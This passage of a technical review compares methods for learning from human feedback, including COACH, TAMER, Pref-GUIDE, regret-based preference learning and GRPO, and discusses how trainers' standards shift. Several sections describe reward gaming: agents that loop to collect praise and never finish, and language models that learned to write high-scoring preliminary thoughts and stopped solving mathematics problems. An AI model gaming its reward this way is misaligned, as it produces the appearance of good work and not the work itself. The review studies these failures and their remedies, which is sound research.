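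The argument for **correctness feedback** is the weakest. The agent earns 1 at every step under the target policy, for a total of 1 + γ + γ² + …, and every mistake removes a term from this sum, so the target behaviour collects the most praise. Shah and colleagues then show that if the learner's policy is within a distance δ of the best policy for collecting praise, its loss on the real task is at most W × δ, where W is a limit on the size of the task's values.

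The proof assumes that δ is small, but nothing in the method ensures this. Even true gradient ascent guarantees only a stationary point, as Nota and Thomas explain, and that can be a mediocre policy. The theorem shows that an agent that is nearly perfect at collecting correctness feedback will also be nearly perfect at the task, but it doesn't show that E-COACH becomes such an agent.

The definition of W also mistakenly uses values only at the starting state. If the only reward comes at the goal, values near the goal are larger than at the start, so the stated limit is too low. Using the largest value in any state fixes this.

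The more serious assumption is that the feedback never ends. Suppose the correct path to the goal has seven steps, γ is 0.99, and the comments stop on arrival:

| Behaviour | Total discounted feedback |
|---|---|
| Seven correct steps, then the episode ends | 6.79 |
| One correct step forward and one wrong step back, forever | 50.25 |
| Correct steps forever | 100 |

The theorem compares the second and third rows, where the target policy scores higher. In an ordinary training session, the trainer stops once the dog reaches the goal, so the choice is between the first two rows, and an agent that maximised total feedback would pace.

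E-COACH might still learn the path in practice, because gradient ascent starts from a particular policy and does not search for the best loop. But the proof does not guarantee this. A designer who wants to use the theorem has to continue the feedback after the dog reaches the goal, for instance by giving it 1 point for every step it stays there.

### Two simulations that disagree

Shah and colleagues also tested E-COACH, TAMER and Q-learning on a 10 × 10 grid. They ran each learner ten times for 150 episodes, cut episodes off after 1,000 steps, and averaged the rewards. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did poorly with task rewards and had difficulty with advantages.

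Shah and colleagues found that Q-learning learned from both action feedback and advantage feedback. This contradicts the 2017 results of MacGlashan and colleagues, where it avoided the goal under action feedback and mostly struggled under advantage feedback. Shah and colleagues do not explain the difference. They say they lack a proof for Q-learning with advantages, and suggest that gradually lowering its learning rate might stabilise it.

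One possible cause is what happened at the goal. Q-learning should learn from correctness feedback if the comments continue after the agent reaches the goal, and should avoid the goal if they stop and the discount factor γ is high. Shah and colleagues don't report γ for this test or how an episode ended, so it is hard to tell which case applies. The number of runs may also matter. If 14% of Q-learning runs fail under advantage feedback, as in 2017, there is a 22% chance that ten runs will include no failures.

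The two studies agree about TAMER more closely than Shah and colleagues suggest. They cite the 2017 results as evidence that TAMER can do well with advantage feedback. In those results, TAMER's median run roughly caught up with COACH after about ten episodes, but 29% of runs never improved.

Neither study compared E-COACH with the original COACH. The case for E-COACH rests on the mathematics and on a test in which Q-learning, a much older method, did equally well.

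### When the praise came from people

The best evidence about adding up real comments comes from experiments with TAMER. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone used models of the comments that 19 people had given while teaching a simulated car to rock its way up a hill. They trained new agents to maximise the predicted comments with different discount factors γ. The agents had the worst possible performance with all 19 models at γ = 1, and with 18 of them at γ = 0.99. Some agents drove well for hundreds of episodes before their performance collapsed, so a short test can miss the problem.

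The trainers had given those comments to an agent that chose actions only for immediate praise, and they might have commented differently to one that also took future praise into account. Knox and Stone therefore had 42 people teach a simulated robot to cross a maze of 30 squares, with the discount factor γ set before training began. The success rate fell as γ rose. Robots with γ = 0 completed all five trips significantly more often than those with γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) or γ = 1 (p = 0.0006). The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not significant, but each group had only 7 to 10 people.

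In 35 of the 42 cases, the trainer's comments contained a loop with a positive total. Even among trainers who criticised more than they praised, half had created one. Some trainers adapted, and one with γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Such adaptation is a poor basis for a training method, because it requires people to discover that praise does harm.

In a COACH agent, λ has the same effect on later comments as γ had in these experiments. The numbers do not apply exactly to COACH, because the maze robot planned its route from a learned model of the comments, while COACH adjusts its policy directly. But the comments came from real trainers, and most of those comments would have rewarded an agent for moving in a loop.

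In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) found a remedy that doesn't require the trainer to change. When the robot reached the goal, the program treated its return to the start as an ordinary step, so praise on the next trip also counted in favour of finishing the last one. With 107 new participants, robots that gave more weight to future reward no longer did worse. Robots with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success, although the differences between discount factors below 1 were not significant.

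Robots that looked ahead also learned something about the goal itself. The researchers took robots that had learned the route and started them from ten squares off the usual path. With γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 reached the goal from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the route, 9 of the 19 found another way round, compared with 1 of 14 robots with γ = 0.9 and none with a lower γ. The drawback of applying each comment only to the step it follows is that the robot learns only which steps earn praise, so it has no way to find a new route.

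This success depended on a planner that updated all 30 squares about 40 times for every step the robot took. A second planner concentrated on squares near the robot, as a program must in a larger world. With that planner, the robot took an average of 272 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 with the full planner. The robot received praise early in nearby squares, which then looked better than unexplored ones, so it stayed among them. COACH learns only from the states it visits, and a long trace could trap it in the same way.

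Real-time COACH already has a version of the remedy, because it never resets its traces. If the dog starts a new trip at once, the trainer's praise on that trip also credits the step that completed the previous one. E-COACH loses this effect because it resets its traces. Resetting is sensible after a demonstration that went badly, but if the trainer praises every correct step, resetting makes finishing less attractive.

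### Limiting how much comments add up

The same problem has also appeared in language models. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems using a second model that scored each solution step. The scorer had learned from people's labels of whether steps were correct, so its scores were a form of correctness feedback. When training added up the scores, the models learned to write preliminary thoughts, which scored well, and stopped solving the problems.

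Cheng and colleagues instead valued each step by the lowest score still to come. Training with this rule matched the performance of methods that check the final answer, and took about 30% as many training steps. On the dog's seven-step path, the rule would give the correct route a value of 1 and pacing a value of 0, because every loop contains a wrong step. With a live trainer, though, the rule would be harsh, because one mistaken "bad" near the goal would cancel the praise for every step before it.

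Deep COACH offers a milder option, which is to start a new window after every comment. Each decision then gets credit from only the next comment, so praise never accumulates. When the dog is one step from the goal, finishing earns 1, while turning back earns only λ, from the praise for the following step forward, so finishing is better for any λ below 1. If the trainer says nothing until the dog arrives, a long enough window can still cover the whole route.

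This should let one setting handle both frequent comments and rare rewards, although Arumugam and colleagues did not test it for that purpose. It works poorly when a dog must accept a small penalty to reach a large reward. If the only way to the gate leads through a puddle and the trainer scolds the dog for getting wet, the steps towards the puddle get the scolding and none of the later praise.

The table lists the settings that the simulations, the mathematics and the experiments with people support. "Short" means that λ raised to the number of steps between comments is well below 0.6.

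| What the comments resemble | Suitable method | Setting | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for results only | Q-learning, E-COACH, or COACH with a long trace | Match λ to the task's discount factor and cover the whole route | Learning is slow if the agent seldom reaches the goal |
| Right or wrong for every action | TAMER or COACH | Short trace | With a long trace, the agent may loop instead of finishing |
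| Exact advantages | COACH | λ = 0, or just long enough to cover reaction time | A long trace adds noise |
| Advantages plus lasting praise, as people seem to give | COACH | Short trace for routine comments, long trace for an occasional comment on a whole sequence | Frequent use of the long trace rewards the agent for not finishing |
| Silence after the best action, criticism in proportion after others | COACH, or a method that adds up comments | Any trace length | Regular praise can create a loop |
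| Not known in advance | COACH | Short trace, or one that restarts after every comment | The agent may avoid steps that bring a small penalty before a large reward |

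## Working with untrained trainers whose standards shift

The people who trained the TurtleBot and the Minecraft agent had helped design the learning rules, so they knew what effect each comment would have, but someone who buys a robot will not know this. The largest study of live feedback from ordinary people used a different learning rule from COACH, but its recordings show how untrained trainers rate an agent. Later researchers have used the recordings to handle ratings that drift during a session.

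### Fifty people with no experience

In a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, 50 adults used a mouse to rate agents that bowled, searched a maze for treasure or played hide-and-seek. The adults knew nothing about the algorithms or the tasks, and the researchers told them only to assess the agent's performance. The method, GUIDE, added each rating to the game's reward and passed the total to a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Meanwhile, a neural network learned to predict the person's ratings. After ten minutes the person stopped, and the network supplied the ratings for another ten.

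Ordinary people trained useful agents this way. Averaged over all 50 trainers, GUIDE clearly beat learning from the game's rewards alone in both maze games, and it beat a version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. In bowling, the methods performed about equally. The trainers varied a lot, and those who scored well on tests of mentally rotating and fitting shapes tended to train better agents.

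The comparison with Deep TAMER is uneven because GUIDE also learned from the game's rewards, while Deep TAMER learned only from the ratings. The study shows that untrained people can help an agent learn. It does not show that they can do so when their comments are interpreted relative to the agent's current policy, because Zhang and colleagues did not test COACH.

GUIDE treats ratings as rewards, which normally creates a risk of positive reward cycles. The maze games were partly protected because ratings ran from −1 to 1 and the game deducted 1 point for every step. Even a loop that earned the highest rating at every step would total zero, while reaching the treasure earned 10 points.

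The network that replaced the trainer had a different weakness. It predicted a rating from only the state and the action, as if a person would always rate the same behaviour the same way. If people's standards change, its prediction averages an early "good" with a later "bad".

### The same behaviour, rated differently

Ji and Chen suspected that people reward an agent for exploring early in training, then penalise the same exploration once they expect the agent to head for the goal. To check, they went back to the GUIDE recordings, in which each rating belongs to a short clip of three images and the agent's actions. They used a pre-trained vision network to turn the clips into lists of numbers, then plotted them so that similar clips lay close together. In the maze games, neighbouring clips often had very different ratings. The pattern was weaker in bowling.

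They also looked at individual clips from one participant. For each of eight clips per game, they found the most similar clip from at least 100 steps earlier or later. Many pairs looked nearly identical but received very different ratings.

This shows that the ratings were inconsistent, but it is weak evidence for the suspected cause. The plots show how much ratings vary among similar clips, not whether ratings fall as the agent improves. Some of the variation could also come from the fixed correction for reaction time. If a participant took two seconds to respond instead of the assumed one second, the correction would match the rating to the wrong clip.

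Pref-GUIDE, the method Ji and Chen built on this observation, keeps GUIDE's live phase and changes only what happens after the trainer leaves. It compares ratings given within five seconds of each other, and trains a network to give the better-rated clip a higher score. If the scores of clips A and B are r(A) and r(B), the model's probability that the person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

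Training adjusts the network's scores to make the recorded comparisons as likely as possible. The network then rates the agent's behaviour in place of the person.

The window moves forward one rating at a time, so the method uses many comparisons more than once. At two ratings a second, a ten-minute session gives 1,200 ratings and about 53,600 comparisons, but only about 10,800 of these are distinct. Two neighbouring ratings appear together in nine windows, while two ratings 4.5 seconds apart appear together in only one. The method therefore gives the most weight to comparisons between ratings made close together, when the trainer's standard has had the least time to change.

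### What a five-second window removes

Suppose a person's rating is the quality of the behaviour minus the standard they currently expect, and that this standard rises steadily by 1 point, half the width of the scale, over ten minutes. The difference between the ratings of a clip from the start and one from the end would then be off by 1 point. Over five seconds, the standard rises by only 0.008 points, far less than the 0.1-point difference Pref-GUIDE requires to count one clip as better. The standard therefore almost cancels when two ratings given five seconds apart are compared, as a baseline cancels in the COACH update.

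The standard cancels out only if it is the same for both clips. Under COACH's reading, each situation has its own standard, because the agent may be reliable in one and very poor in another. For the dog at the flower bed, the advantage of the long way round falls from +2.8 to −2.8 as the dog's habits improve. Suppose the dog also takes a step elsewhere in the garden that it has already mastered, with an advantage of zero. A trainer comparing the two would prefer the long way round in the first week and the mastered step in the third. These judgements contradict each other even though each comparison spans only five seconds.

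A short window also discards information that COACH would use. A difference of 0.2 points between two ratings counts as much as a difference of 1.9. Five seconds of uniformly terrible behaviour and five seconds of uniformly excellent behaviour both produce only ties. The method needs frequent, finely graded ratings, because a trainer who presses "good" or "bad" once a second gives about five comments per window, and any two with the same sign are a tie.

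Comparisons do not determine the zero point of the scores, either. Adding 2 to every score leaves all the differences unchanged, so the network fits the data equally well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that such a shift can reverse a task that ends at a goal. If a penalty of 1 point per step becomes a reward of 1 point, the agent earns more by never reaching the goal. In the maze games, nothing in Pref-GUIDE's training objective keeps the learned score below the 1 point deducted for each step. The good results suggest that this did little harm there, perhaps because an episode lasted at most 15 seconds.

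### Pooling fifty opinions

Ji and Chen first trained a separate network for each person. With the 15 people who scored highest on the cognitive tests, this version beat GUIDE in all three games. With all 50, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure game. One person's ratings may be too unreliable, and turning them into comparisons does not help if the person was not paying attention.

Their second version has all 50 networks vote on each pair of clips. If 30 networks score the first clip higher, 10 score the second higher and 10 score them about equally, the pair gets a label of (30 + 5) / 50 = 0.7. A new network learns from these labels and guides every agent. This version did best, and in both maze games it outperformed a detailed reward written by experts. Training one network on everyone's raw comparisons did well in bowling but worse than voting in the mazes. A majority vote,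 which would turn 0.7 into 1, was also worse than keeping the degree of agreement.

Voting takes much more human time. Each agent had one live trainer for ten minutes or less, but the network that guided it afterwards used about eight hours of ratings in each maze game. Pooling also assumes that everyone wants the same thing, which is reasonable when the task is to find treasure but less so when a household robot is learning where its owner keeps the cups.

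The voting probably works because individual errors point in different directions and average out. It does not work by identifying good trainers and ignoring bad ones, since people with low test scores agreed with the consensus about as often as anyone else. The bottom 15 made up 30% of the group and supplied between 29% and 30% of the winning votes.

### Policy dependence, fatigue or noise

When Ji and Chen removed the five-second window in an ablation test and compared clips from any part of the session, the agents performed worse. If the ratings contained only independent random errors, comparisons across ten minutes would be as reliable as comparisons across five seconds, so something in the ratings probably changes slowly. This could be the trainer's view of the agent, tiredness, or a gradual change in how the person uses the scale. Clips from the same few seconds also show similar parts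 of the maze, which may make them easier to compare.

An experiment could separate these causes by changing the agent and the trainer's condition independently. The table gives the expected effect on ratings of half-good behaviour.

| Change late in the session | If ratings depend on the policy | If the trainer is tired | If ratings are only noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay a clip from the start | Lower rating, but only if the agent has improved since | Weaker rating, whether or not the agent has improved | No consistent change |
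| Bring back an early version of the agent | Ratings rise again once the trainer notices | No recovery | No consistent change |
| Give the trainer a break and keep the policy fixed | No change | Ratings recover | No consistent change |

Trainers may also raise their standards because time has passed and they think the agent should have learned by now. Their ratings would then fall even if the agent had not improved, as they would with fatigue, but a break would not restore them.

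The existing recordings could partly answer the question without a new experiment. Zhang and colleagues saved versions of each agent during training, and the 50 agents improved at different speeds. If ratings depend on the policy, people whose agents improved quickly should start giving aimless exploration low ratings sooner than those whose agents improved slowly. If fatigue is the cause, both groups should change at about the same time. The comparison should track changes within each person, because a strict trainer may give low ratings from the start and also produce a better agent.

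*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* describes feedback as depending on the state of the person, the interface and the agent. The designer of a new study could therefore log, with every comment, the agent's policy, the time since the trainer's last break and what was on the screen.

### Can trainers tell that the agent has improved?

A trainer who judges actions against the agent's usual behaviour needs to notice when that behaviour changes. *Assessing Policy Updates* tested this with 280 people in a small grid game. The agent gained points for collecting blue and green balls and lost points for collecting red ones, entering lava and taking extra steps. Participants watched it play and marked what it should have done differently. The program then selected a ready-made policy that agreed better with their corrections. After each of five rounds, most participants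 saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep.

Participants knew that an update could make the agent worse. In the group that had to accept every update, the agent improved 74% of the time on the board where people had given feedback, but only 65% of the time when averaged over 18 different boards.

When an update had made the agent better, people who saw both policies on the original board correctly judged its effect there 89.8% of the time. But when an update made the agent worse across the 18 boards, they chose the better policy only 42.0% of the time, so they accepted most of the harmful updates. Another group, which saw the two policies on a board where their scores differed most, chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Participants nevertheless felt that the original board showed more clearly how their feedback had changed the agent.

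The updates in this study were swaps between finished policies, which are larger and more abrupt than the small steps COACH takes, so gradual changes may be even harder to notice. Choosing the most revealing board also required the game's true scoring rule, which a COACH agent does not have. A designer could instead show situations where the old and new policies choose different actions, although some of those differences will not matter.

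If a trainer misjudges the agent's average score, the error cancels out of COACH's expected update when comments have exact sizes, but not when the trainer has only "good" and "bad" buttons. Suppose the untrained dog at the three doors averages 1.1 points, but its trainer believes it already averages 4.4. The trainer then scolds the dog for choosing the garden, worth 4 points, as well as for choosing the street. The expected update still improves the dog's score, but only about a quarter as fast as it would if the comments had the correct signs.

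Trainers tend to assume that updates help, which mainly slows learning. Failing to notice that a dog has improved is worse, because it can strengthen a mediocre habit. Once the dog averages 4.4 points and goes to the garden 60% of the time, a trainer who still thinks it averages 1.1 praises the garden. The expected push on that preference is then +0.24, when it should be −0.24.

Seeing how an agent behaves can change how people judge other clips. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed one group a video of a simulated car driving safely and another a video of it drifting and crashing, while a third group saw no video. Everyone then compared the same pairs of clips, each pair containing one faster and one more cautious drive. People who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen safe driving (p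 = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

Dandekar and colleagues based this analysis on 46 people per group and used only answers given with extremely high confidence. The result fits the virtual-dog experiment, in which people's comments on one step depended on the dog's past. They recommend regularly showing people what the current policy does, using a representative sample of its behaviour. Showing only successes would also change people's judgements, but it would be manipulation.

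### Better than the agent, or as good as possible?

Not everyone who uses advantages to model human judgement compares an action with the agent's current policy. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare it with perfect play. They define the regret of a short clip σ as

regret(σ) = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

where the star means that the agent behaves optimally from then on. The regret of a perfect clip is zero, and every mistake adds to it. The model predicts that people usually prefer the clip with less regret:

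P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(σ₁) − regret(σ₂)))

In the flower bed example, the regrets are 0 for the edge path, 4 for the long way round and 8 for crossing the bed, however the dog usually behaves. Under the model, the chance that a person prefers the edge path to the long way round is 98% in both the first week and the third.

To test the model, Knox and colleagues taught 50 people the rules of a delivery game, let them drive the van, then collected 1,812 preferences between pairs of clips. When the researchers held the difference in reward constant, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed for what came next. Regret predicted their choices better than collected reward did, although training from preferences usually assumes that people favour the clip that collects more reward. Rewards learned with the regret model also led to better driving.

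This is good evidence that people look beyond the rewards in a clip, but it does not show that they use a fixed standard. The participants did not watch an agent learn, so they had no current policy to compare the clips with. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes the opposite approach and tries to get people to follow the preference model the learner assumes.

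Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, turned the regret model into a method that needs no reward at all. They work in a version of reinforcement learning that also values variety in the agent's actions. In that setting, the optimal advantage is proportional to the logarithm of the best policy's probabilities:

A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a|s)

The learner can therefore replace each advantage with the log probability of its own policy. It then adjusts the policy until the clips people prefer have higher total log probabilities than the clips they reject. If P is the probability that the current policy assigns to the person's choice, and discounting is left out, each comparison changes the parameters in the direction

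(1 − P) × α × [Σ ∇log π(preferred clip) − Σ ∇log π(rejected clip)]

This looks much like a COACH update, with "good" for every action in one clip and "bad" for every action in the other. The factor 1 − P shrinks as the policy comes to agree with the person, so the learner produces the diminishing returns that in COACH are supposed to come from the trainer's fading praise. Because the standard is fixed, old comparisons do not go out of date the way stored COACH comments do.

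A fixed standard has its own problem, which Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) call likelihood mismatch in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*. A good early choice can look bad because the agent acted poorly afterwards. If the learner assumes that every clip came from a perfect agent, it attributes the poor result to that choice or to chance. Their method, PPL, labels each clip with the policy that produced it. It keeps the best possible result as the standard, but values each action by what that policy would go on to achieve.

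The readings differ in the version of the three doors with a corridor behind the middle one. The middle door is worth 4 points to the dog, which usually chooses badly in the corridor, and would be worth 12 to a dog that chose perfectly. The table gives the score for choosing the middle door when the dog averages 1.1 points, leaving out the bonus for variety.

| Method | Standard of comparison | What happens after the choice | Score |
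|---|---|---|---|
| COACH | The dog's current average, 1.1 | The dog keeps its habits: 4 | +2.9 |
| Regret model, Contrastive Preference Learning | The best possible result, 12 | The dog chooses perfectly: 12 | 0 |
| PPL | The best possible result, 12 | The dog keeps its habits: 4 | −8 |

A trainer might praise the dog, say nothing or scold it severely, and each response would be correct under one of these methods. Dandekar and colleagues' model allows other responses too, because it uses the policy the trainer expects the agent to have after training.

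The designer would learn less about a person's standard from a choice between two doors than from single comments, because the standard is the same for two actions that start from the same situation, and so it cancels. COACH and PPL both rank the right door (10 points) above the middle one (4 points), while the regret model ranks the middle door first. The designer can use such comparisons to learn what people expect the dog to do next, but not whether they measure it against its usual behaviour or against perfection. Single comments can help with the second question. Optimal advantages are never positive, so someone who used them literally as feedback would never praise anything. People praise often, which is evidence that they don't use optimal advantages this way, unless they put zero somewhere else.

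Cho and colleagues tested PPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks with recordings from policies of different quality. With one comparison per clip, PPL's success rate averaged 66%, compared with 40% for Contrastive Preference Learning and 58% for a method that learns a reward. A program had labelled the clips by estimated regret, so the test shows that recording the policy helps if people judge as PPL assumes, but not whether they do. When the researchers replaced the policy labels with guesses, performance fell slightly on recordings from one policy and much more on recordings from a mix of policies.

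People should not necessarily assume that the agent will act perfectly. In a simulation by Dandekar and colleagues, an agent crossing a grid with cliffs usually scored best when the simulated trainer knew how often it slipped at random. When slips affected half its moves, it scored −8.45 with a trainer who expected none and −7.36 with one who knew about them. An agent that never slipped scored 7.92 with a trainer who knew this and 3.47 with one who expected slips half the time. But when 10% of moves were random, a trainer who expected no slips did better than one who knew the true rate.

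### When the learner makes the comparison

Many developers of language models avoid relying on a person's sense of the current policy, because their training programs can calculate the comparison. GRPO, the group-relative method used in the replay experiments on mathematics problems, subtracts the average score of the model's answers to a question from the score of each one. (The usual version also divides by how widely the scores vary.)

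Suppose a model writes eight answers, and a checker gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two are correct, the average is 0.25, and subtracting it gives each correct answer +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Later, when six are correct, the average is 0.75, so a correct answer gets +0.25 and a wrong one −0.75. With the same averages, an answer given partial credit of 0.5 would go from +0.25 to −0.25. The training signal changes because the model's answers have improved, even though the checker's standard stays the same.

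GRPO's group average does the same job as V in the advantage. In COACH, the trainer estimates this baseline from memory, whereas GRPO measures it over several attempts from the same starting point. Repeating attempts is easy for a chatbot or a simulated robot, but a real robot car cannot drive round the same bend eight times before the trainer comments on the first attempt.

Group scoring also tolerates a person whose standards shift, as long as they rate the whole group at about the same time. If they are half a point stricter than last week, all eight scores fall by half a point and the subtraction removes the change. Pref-GUIDE uses the same cancellation on ratings from the same few seconds, but those ratings usually come from different situations. Rating several attempts from one situation in one sitting would deal with both the shifting standards and the differences between situations.

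If the program gives two answers, it can learn from a person's choice between them instead of a score. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) have the current model answer a question more than once and train a second model to predict which answer people would choose. An answer with an 80% chance of being chosen over another gets 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3, and the other gets −0.3. Because both answers come from the current model, an average answer is chosen half the time and gets zero. As the model improves, the answers it is compared with improve too, so an answer of the same quality gets a lower value.

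The method matched a conventional one trained on 200,000 choices while using fewer than 20,000. A larger language model trained on human feedback made the choices, so the experiment did not test how people's standards change. Training eventually collapsed unless the researchers added a small positive constant to every signal. This constant would cancel on average in the basic COACH update, but it need not here, because the program trains on some of the best and worst answers instead of a random sample.

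In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) again interpret human judgements in relation to the policy. They argue that someone who reads half a solution imagines how it will continue and compares it with what the writer could have done. Their method, RePO, uses the same kind of score as PPL. It takes account of the policy that wrote the text, but still uses the best possible policy as its standard rather than the model's current average. They report consistent gains on mathematics problems and human preference data.

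*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes PAHF, an assistant that keeps learning from its users after release. It records each user's preferences in a written memory, asks a question when an instruction is unclear, and revises the memory when the user corrects it. In one example, a user who prefers tea when she is sleepy switches to coffee, and the assistant learns this only after bringing her tea. Liang and colleagues prove that if the assistant isn't corrected after it acts, its expected number of mistakes can keep growing in proportion to the number of tasks. With such corrections, it needs to make only about one mistake for each change of preference, provided its instructions are otherwise clear.

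PAHF takes a change in feedback to mean that the user wants something different, rather than treating feedback as relative to the agent's current policy. In COACH, the trainer's feedback can change while the target policy stays the same. PAHF avoids confusing these two kinds of change partly by storing only remarks that contain information about preferences. It ignores a simple "thank you", so it cannot mistake less frequent thanks for a change in preferences, but it also cannot learn from praise.
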